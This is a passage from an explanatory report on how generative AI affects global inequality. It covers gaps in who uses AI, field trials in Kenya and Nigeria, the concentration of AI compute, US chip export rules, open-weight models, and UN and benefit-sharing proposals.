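National averages also hide differences in who uses AI within a country. *Global Evidence on Gender Gaps and Generative AI* (Otis, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024) pooled 18 studies covering more than 140,000 people and found that women used the tools less than men in nearly every region, sector and occupation, by roughly a fifth overall. The gap persisted even when researchers gave men and women the same chance to try the technology. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), which draws on OpenAI's own records, seems to contradict this. About 80 per cent of active users had typically masculine first names in the months after ChatGPT's launch, but only 48 per cent did by June 2025.

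Both results can be true. The pooled studies mostly describe 2023 and 2024, when OpenAI's records also showed more male users. The two results also measure different things, because OpenAI's figure counts a woman who opens ChatGPT once a week the same as a man who uses it all day, and it leaves out other AI products. A worldwide balance can also hide gaps within countries, for example if men are 60 per cent of users in one country and 40 per cent in another with the same number of users. The early gender gap on ChatGPT has probably closed overall, but this doesn't show that women in rural Zambia are as likely to use it as men there.

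The age gap is larger. Chatterji and colleagues found that nearly half of adults' messages came from people under 26. This may favour poor countries, whose populations are younger. More educated people are also more likely to use AI, and education may affect what they get from it. Anthropic had Claude estimate how many years of schooling a reader would need to understand each prompt and each answer, and the two estimates were closely correlated across countries (above 0.92). Anthropic suggests that better-educated countries may therefore benefit more. That is possible, but people with little schooling may need answers written at their own level.

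### Two field trials

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) randomly gave 640 small-business owners in Kenya either a standard business guide or a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp. After several months, the adviser had made no difference to business performance on average. But it raised performance by about 15 per cent for owners whose businesses had been doing well at the start, and lowered it by about 8 per cent for those whose businesses had been doing badly.

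Both groups used the adviser. The researchers suspect from the chat logs that struggling owners asked about harder problems, where general advice is less useful or even harmful. That analysis was exploratory. The model is also old now, and a current one might not cause the same harm. Still, the trial shows that equal access to a tool can widen a gap, in this case between neighbours who both had a phone and a connection.

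*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) reports better results for schoolchildren. Over six weeks, first-year senior secondary students in Nigeria practised English after school with Microsoft Copilot, while a randomly chosen control group did not. The Copilot group's English scores rose by 0.23 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. Girls gained more than boys, and students with higher initial marks gained more than those with lower ones.

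The control group had no extra lessons, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the chatbot from the effect of additional study with a teacher in the room. This matters less to a ministry deciding whether to run the programme than to someone asking what AI itself contributes. The result is also weak evidence of what a pupil would gain alone at home with a phone. Nearly everyone in the Nigerian trial seems to have benefited, while some Kenyans ended up worse off, but in both trials those who started out stronger gained most.

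### Will poor countries diverge or catch up?

Economists disagree about how AI will affect the gap between rich and poor countries. The argument that the gap will widen starts with wages. In *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?*, Alonso, Berg and colleagues (2020) modeled a rich and a poor country that differ only in their initial productivity, treating AI as a kind of capital that can replace workers. Wages are higher in the rich country, so firms there save more by replacing workers and invest more in AI. The higher returns there then draw investment away from the poor country, whose output falls for a time. If AI replaces only unskilled workers, the poor country can lose permanently, because what its workers produce becomes cheaper on world markets.

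The model predates chatbots and treats AI as something a country must invest in before it can benefit. But a clinic in Malawi can rent a language model by the token without building a data centre. Cheap access doesn't remove the threat to exports, however. If a company in London can replace a call centre in Manila with software, the Philippines loses that export income no matter how cheaply Filipinos can use the same software.

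Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund reach a similar conclusion by another route in *The Global Impact of AI: Mind the Gap* (2025). Their model of the world economy has three main inputs:

- how much of each country's work AI could affect, which is more where more people work in offices;
- how prepared the country is, for example in skills and digital infrastructure;
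- how easily it can get the necessary data and technology.

One projection is that AI could raise growth in advanced economies by more than twice as much as in low-income countries. Better preparation and access would shrink the difference but probably not remove it. Poor countries would still gain, but they would fall further behind rich ones. This gap follows fairly directly from the projection's three inputs, which all favour rich countries. The important question is whether the inputs leave out anything that favours poor ones.

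AI could help poor countries catch up because expertise is scarce and expensive there, so making it cheap could be worth more than in rich countries. An economic model that ties the gains to work people already do will give little weight to services that hardly exist, such as specialist medical advice in a district without a specialist. Some evidence suggests that AI can spread expertise. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, as their employer introduced an AI assistant. The agents resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour on average, and the least experienced improved most. But the assistant had learned from the firm's own best agents and handled a narrow range of problems. The Kenyan business owners could ask about anything, and the weakest among them did worse.

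By Microsoft's latest rates, the North has 1.78 times as many users per person as the South. The average user in the South would therefore have to gain about 1.78 times as much, as a share of income, for the two regions to grow equally fast, and more than that for the South to catch up. A gain that large seems possible for a Nigerian pupil who would otherwise have no tutor, but the average gain among the Kenyan business owners was zero.

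## Counts of computing power and the record of policy: who controls supply

A clinic in Malawi can pay per token to use a language model, but its access depends on a company having the chips to run the model and on that company's government allowing the sale, neither of which Malawi controls.

### How researchers count compute

Nobody keeps a public register of AI chips, so researchers estimate where they are from other records. Epoch AI, a research institute, tracks chips through customs and production data. Its *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, leaving about 18 per cent for all other countries.

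Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026), in *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*, combined public records on 9,946 data centres and identified the ones equipped for AI, partly from signs such as liquid cooling. In 2024 the United States had 67 per cent of the capacity they identified, and they project that its share will be 73 per cent in 2030. This method will miss data centres whose owners disclose little, but it gives nearly the same American share as the customs records.

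Estimates of China's share differ much more. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) cites a Chinese government institute that gives China 39 per cent of "intelligent computing" capacity and the United States 31 per cent. Western counts of Chinese systems are probably too low, and Federal Reserve (2026) staff treat theirs as a lower bound. Smuggling could explain some of the difference. Epoch AI's median estimate is that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit), about a third of China's compute. China would then have the equivalent of about 2 million H100s, or 12 per cent of the 17.1 million that Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives for the world. Even the top of Epoch AI's smuggling range would raise this to only about 17 per cent, so the Chinese and Western estimates are probably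 counting different things. The difference matters little for Malawi, because both counts leave less than a third of the world's compute for all countries other than the United States and China.

### Countries that can train models, run them, or do neither

Some compute is good enough to run a finished model but not to train a large one. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, in *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), used this difference to divide the world into three groups. They listed the 187 cloud regions (clusters of data centres) that six large American and Chinese cloud companies offered in October 2023, and noted which AI chips customers could rent in each.

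- "Compute North" countries host chips suited to training.
- "Compute South" countries host only older chips, more useful for running models.
- "Compute Desert" countries host no AI chips in the public cloud.

If the line falls between Nvidia's V100, launched in 2017, and its A100, launched in 2020, their data put 17 countries in the Compute North and 13 in the Compute South. India is in the Compute North and Switzerland in the Compute South, so the groups do not match the Global North and Global South. South Africa was the only African country with cloud regions, and only one of its three had AI chips, which were V100s.

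The same researchers repeated the count in 2025 and, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, found AI chips in 33 countries, 24 of which could train models. Allowing for some differences in what they counted, several countries had moved from running models to training them, but few countries without AI chips had gained any, and about 160 still had none.

The census counts a cloud region with a few dozen chips the same as one with tens of thousands. Cloud companies keep their chip numbers secret, but experts whom Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed generally agreed that American regions had more chips of any given type. The census also leaves out universities, private clusters and small local providers, so a "desert" country may have some AI chips.

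### Location, ownership and chips

A data centre in Jakarta may belong to an American company and run on Nvidia chips made in Taiwan. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025), in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, therefore ask where data centres are, which country's companies own them, and which country's companies supply their chips.

Ownership of computing power is even more concentrated than its location. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 775 data centre projects outside the United States and found that American companies operate 48 per cent of them, weighted by investment. Worldwide, Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Nvidia supplies over 60 per cent of the total, according to Stanford HAI, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost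 every leading AI chip.

Building a data centre at home gives a government more legal power over AI, but it doesn't end the country's dependence on foreign suppliers. In the Jakarta example, Indonesia can inspect the building and enforce its privacy law there. But the US government can order the American operator to stop serving a customer, and can stop Nvidia from sending replacement chips.

Epoch AI notes that most leading AI developers do not own the chips they use. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) adds that people can use many of these machines remotely, so someone in Zambia can get an answer computed on a chip in Texas. The concentration of compute is therefore good evidence of who controls the supply, but weaker evidence of who benefits.

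### When renting is enough

For the farmer near Mbala, it hardly matters where the model runs. Sending her question to another continent adds a fraction of a second, and a large shared data centre can usually process it more cheaply than a small national one. Renting computing power abroad is less suitable for a hospital that is not allowed to send patient records out of the country, or for a government that fears losing access in a dispute. A country short of foreign currency can also find it hard to pay the rent.

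These worries motivate sovereign AI, a state's effort to control its own models, data or compute instead of depending on foreign suppliers. Brookings (2026) concludes that at most a handful of countries could control everything from minerals to applications, and warns of stranded public investment. Global AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI. A government that bought 10,000 H100s would own about 0.06 per cent of the world total and, if that growth continued, about 0.02 per cent a year later. At that rate, a country would have to more than triple its compute every year to keep up with the leading developers.

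A smaller goal is more realistic. Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* argues that countries could pool just enough compute to make their dependence reversible, so that they could still run an existing model for hospitals and ministries if a foreign supplier cut them off. This fits the World Bank's advice to adapt existing tools before building frontier models. Governments should be more careful with advice from chip sellers. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* describes Nvidia and its then chief executive, Jensen Huang, as a main promoter and a main beneficiary of the term "AI sovereignty".

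### Companies and universities

Universities in rich countries have fallen behind too. In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) found that academic-only teams had become rarer in compute-intensive research, especially on the large models behind chatbots. They worried that companies' systems would get less independent scrutiny. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* shows that companies' share of AI supercomputer performance rose from about 40 per cent in 2019 to about 80 per cent in 2025.

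Public research computers have not closed the gap. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) lists machines such as Isambard-AI in Britain, LUMI in Finland and the PARAM series in India. Isambard-AI has 5,448 chips roughly comparable to H100s, about 0.03 per cent of the world total. Universities can still do useful work with less computing power than Google has. Swiss researchers trained the multilingual model Apertus on a public supercomputer. Testing existing models in Mambwe would take far less computing power and would mostly require Mambwe speakers. India's government also subsidises chips that researchers and start-ups rent from private providers, which avoids the need to build a data centre first.

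### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, during President Biden's last days in office, the United States tried to set limits on AI compute for nearly the whole world. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, divided countries into three tiers:

- Eighteen close allies, such as Britain, Japan and Germany, could buy advanced chips almost without restriction.
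- Most of the world, including India, Poland, Switzerland and nearly all of Africa, faced limits.
- Countries under American arms embargoes, such as China and Russia, could expect a refusal.

CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* calculates that each middle-tier country could import at most about 50,000 H100-equivalents through 2027. Orders of up to about 1,700 needed no licence and did not count towards the cap. A government could double its country's cap by signing an agreement with Washington, and companies that met strict security conditions could get more. The rule also restricted exports of the most advanced models' trained parameters, unless the developer had published them.

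The security argument was that powerful AI could help people build weapons of mass destruction, attack computer systems or run mass surveillance. China could also obtain chips through other countries. Evidence of this smuggling is fairly strong. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) adds that smugglers move to other countries when Washington restricts one country at a time, which is a reason for a worldwide system.

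Critics objected that the rule made most of the world dependent on American permission. The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) called the result a two-tiered world order. CSIS argued that forbidding a country to try to build leading models is very different from telling it that it is unlikely to succeed, and so rejected the defense that few middle-tier countries would have built them anyway. The caps were also crude, since India, with more than 1.4 billion people, would have had the same basic allocation as Switzerland, with about 9 million.

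The rule would have done little direct harm to the poorest countries. CSIS puts the price of 50,000 H100s at about $1.25 billion, far more than Malawi could spend, and individual orders worth about $42 million could have gone through without a licence. The caps also did not prevent a Malawian clinic from renting a model that ran in Virginia. Malaysia had much more to lose, because its data centre capacity was on course to rise from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027. The access argument is therefore strongest for middle-income countries that wanted to build an AI industry.

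On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) cites the burden on companies and the damage to diplomatic relations from treating dozens of countries as second-tier. Officials stopped enforcing the rule at once, but its text remained in the regulations for another 18 months.

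It formally ended on 19 November 2026, with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Sellers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the bureau considers likely smuggling routes. They also need one to send chips to a data centre anywhere in the world that supplies a lot of compute to companies based in arms-embargoed countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold in a technical unit, equivalent to roughly 760 H100s. The embargoed countries include some very poor ones, such as Sudan (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026), but at that threshold the rule should not affect a Sudanese clinic that rents a chatbot.

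The licence requirement for the five countries does not apply to chips for American companies if the seller reports the sale. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Brazil more easily than a Brazilian competitor. People in Brazil can still use AI, but Brazilian companies will find it harder to own the compute.

### Do open-weight models equalise access?

A developer cannot take back an open-weight model once someone has downloaded it, which protects users from being cut off. But users still need a machine with enough memory to run the model. The memory needed is roughly the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes per parameter.

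OLMo 3.1 Think 32B has 32 billion parameters, which take up 64 gigabytes of memory at two bytes each. Compressing each parameter to half a byte, with some loss of quality, reduces this to 16 gigabytes, which a good desktop computer can provide. Stanford HAI reports that the model matches the far larger Grok 4 on several benchmarks.

Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has about 1 trillion parameters. Storing them takes 1,000 gigabytes of memory at one byte each, or 500 at half a byte. An H100 GPU has 80 gigabytes, so even the compressed version needs seven of them. Servers usually hold eight, which would cost about $200,000 at CSIS's prices, excluding the rest of the machine and the electricity. Kimi K2 uses only a small share of its parameters for each token, which reduces the amount of calculation but not the memory it needs.

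A ministry or a university could buy that server, but the farmer near Mbala could not. If her phone has 4 gigabytes of memory, a model with 8 billion parameters at half a byte each would fill all of it and leave nothing for the phone's own software. She could perhaps run a model with 1 or 2 billion parameters, but one that small may well write poor Mambwe. Even the larger open models that Skorobogat and colleagues tested translated poorly through low-resource languages.

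Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that people in Africa used DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, at two to four times the rate elsewhere. But Microsoft's method counts visits to AI services, so the estimate mostly reflects the popularity of DeepSeek's free chatbot, which runs on DeepSeek's servers. It shows that price matters, but not that people in Africa are downloading models and running them.

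The main benefit of open weights for poor users is probably indirect. Several companies can host the same model and compete on price, and a local developer can adapt it for a particular crop or disease without asking permission.

### What the United Nations has set up

In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution, proposed by China, on helping developing countries build AI capacity. It passed without a vote, is not binding and provides no money. In August 2025 the Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It asked the panel for yearly reports, starting in 2026, and scheduled the first full Dialogue for July 2026 in Geneva. The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

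The panel can give governments without their own experts an independent assessment of AI, and the Dialogue gives them a place to raise complaints. Neither can provide chips or require a company to share anything.

Most of the money has only been proposed. In 2025 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, suggested a Global Fund for AI of $1 billion to $3 billion, financed by voluntary contributions, and in February 2026 he named $3 billion as the target. That would come to $1.50 for each of the 2 billion people who are offline. Outside the UN, governments, companies and foundations committed $400 million in February 2025 to Current AI, a partnership for AI in the public interest, but only some of its work concerns poor countries.

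### Sharing the benefits

Benefit sharing gives people and countries that did not develop AI access to it or a share of the income from it. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis et al., 2025) divides the options into sharing resources such as compute, sharing access to AI systems, and sharing financial proceeds. The table compares one version of each with the proposed UN fund.

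| Proposal | Who pays | Who receives | Why the payer might agree | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared compute | Leading states or cloud companies | Governments and researchers | Allies and security promises in return | Chips could reach a rival |
| Subsidised access to models | Developers or donors | Users and local companies | New customers | Recipients stay dependent |
| Windfall Clause | AI companies with enormous profits | Humanity broadly | Goodwill now, at little expected cost | A company that powerful might not pay |
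| Global Fund for AI | Voluntary donors | Developing countries | Influence and development goals | Donors may not contribute |

The Windfall Clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, is a company's promise to give away part of its profits if they become extremely large, made before anyone knows whether they will. In one illustrative schedule, the company gives nothing from yearly profits up to 0.1 per cent of world output, 1 per cent of profits between that level and 1 per cent of world output, and 20 per cent or more of anything higher. If world output is $120 trillion, a company with $1 trillion in profit would pay about $8.8 billion. Because most companies would never pay anything, the promise is easy to sign, but it also does nothing for people who lack access today.

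A leading state has more reason to share compute if it gets something back. The Diffusion Rule offered such a trade, with higher caps for governments that signed agreements with Washington. The Carnegie Endowment doubted that American officials could negotiate dozens of these deals at once. Poor countries would also have little to offer, so a system of trades would probably favour the Gulf states over Malawi.

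Subsidised access could start sooner and would cost little. Someone who has ten exchanges a week with a chatbot, at 2,000 tokens each, uses about 1 million tokens a year. That costs $1 at $1 per million tokens, or $3 in a language that needs three times as many tokens for the same text. Serving 100 million people at the higher figure would cost $300 million a year, a tenth of the UN fund's target. Buying each of them an entry-level phone would cost many times more.
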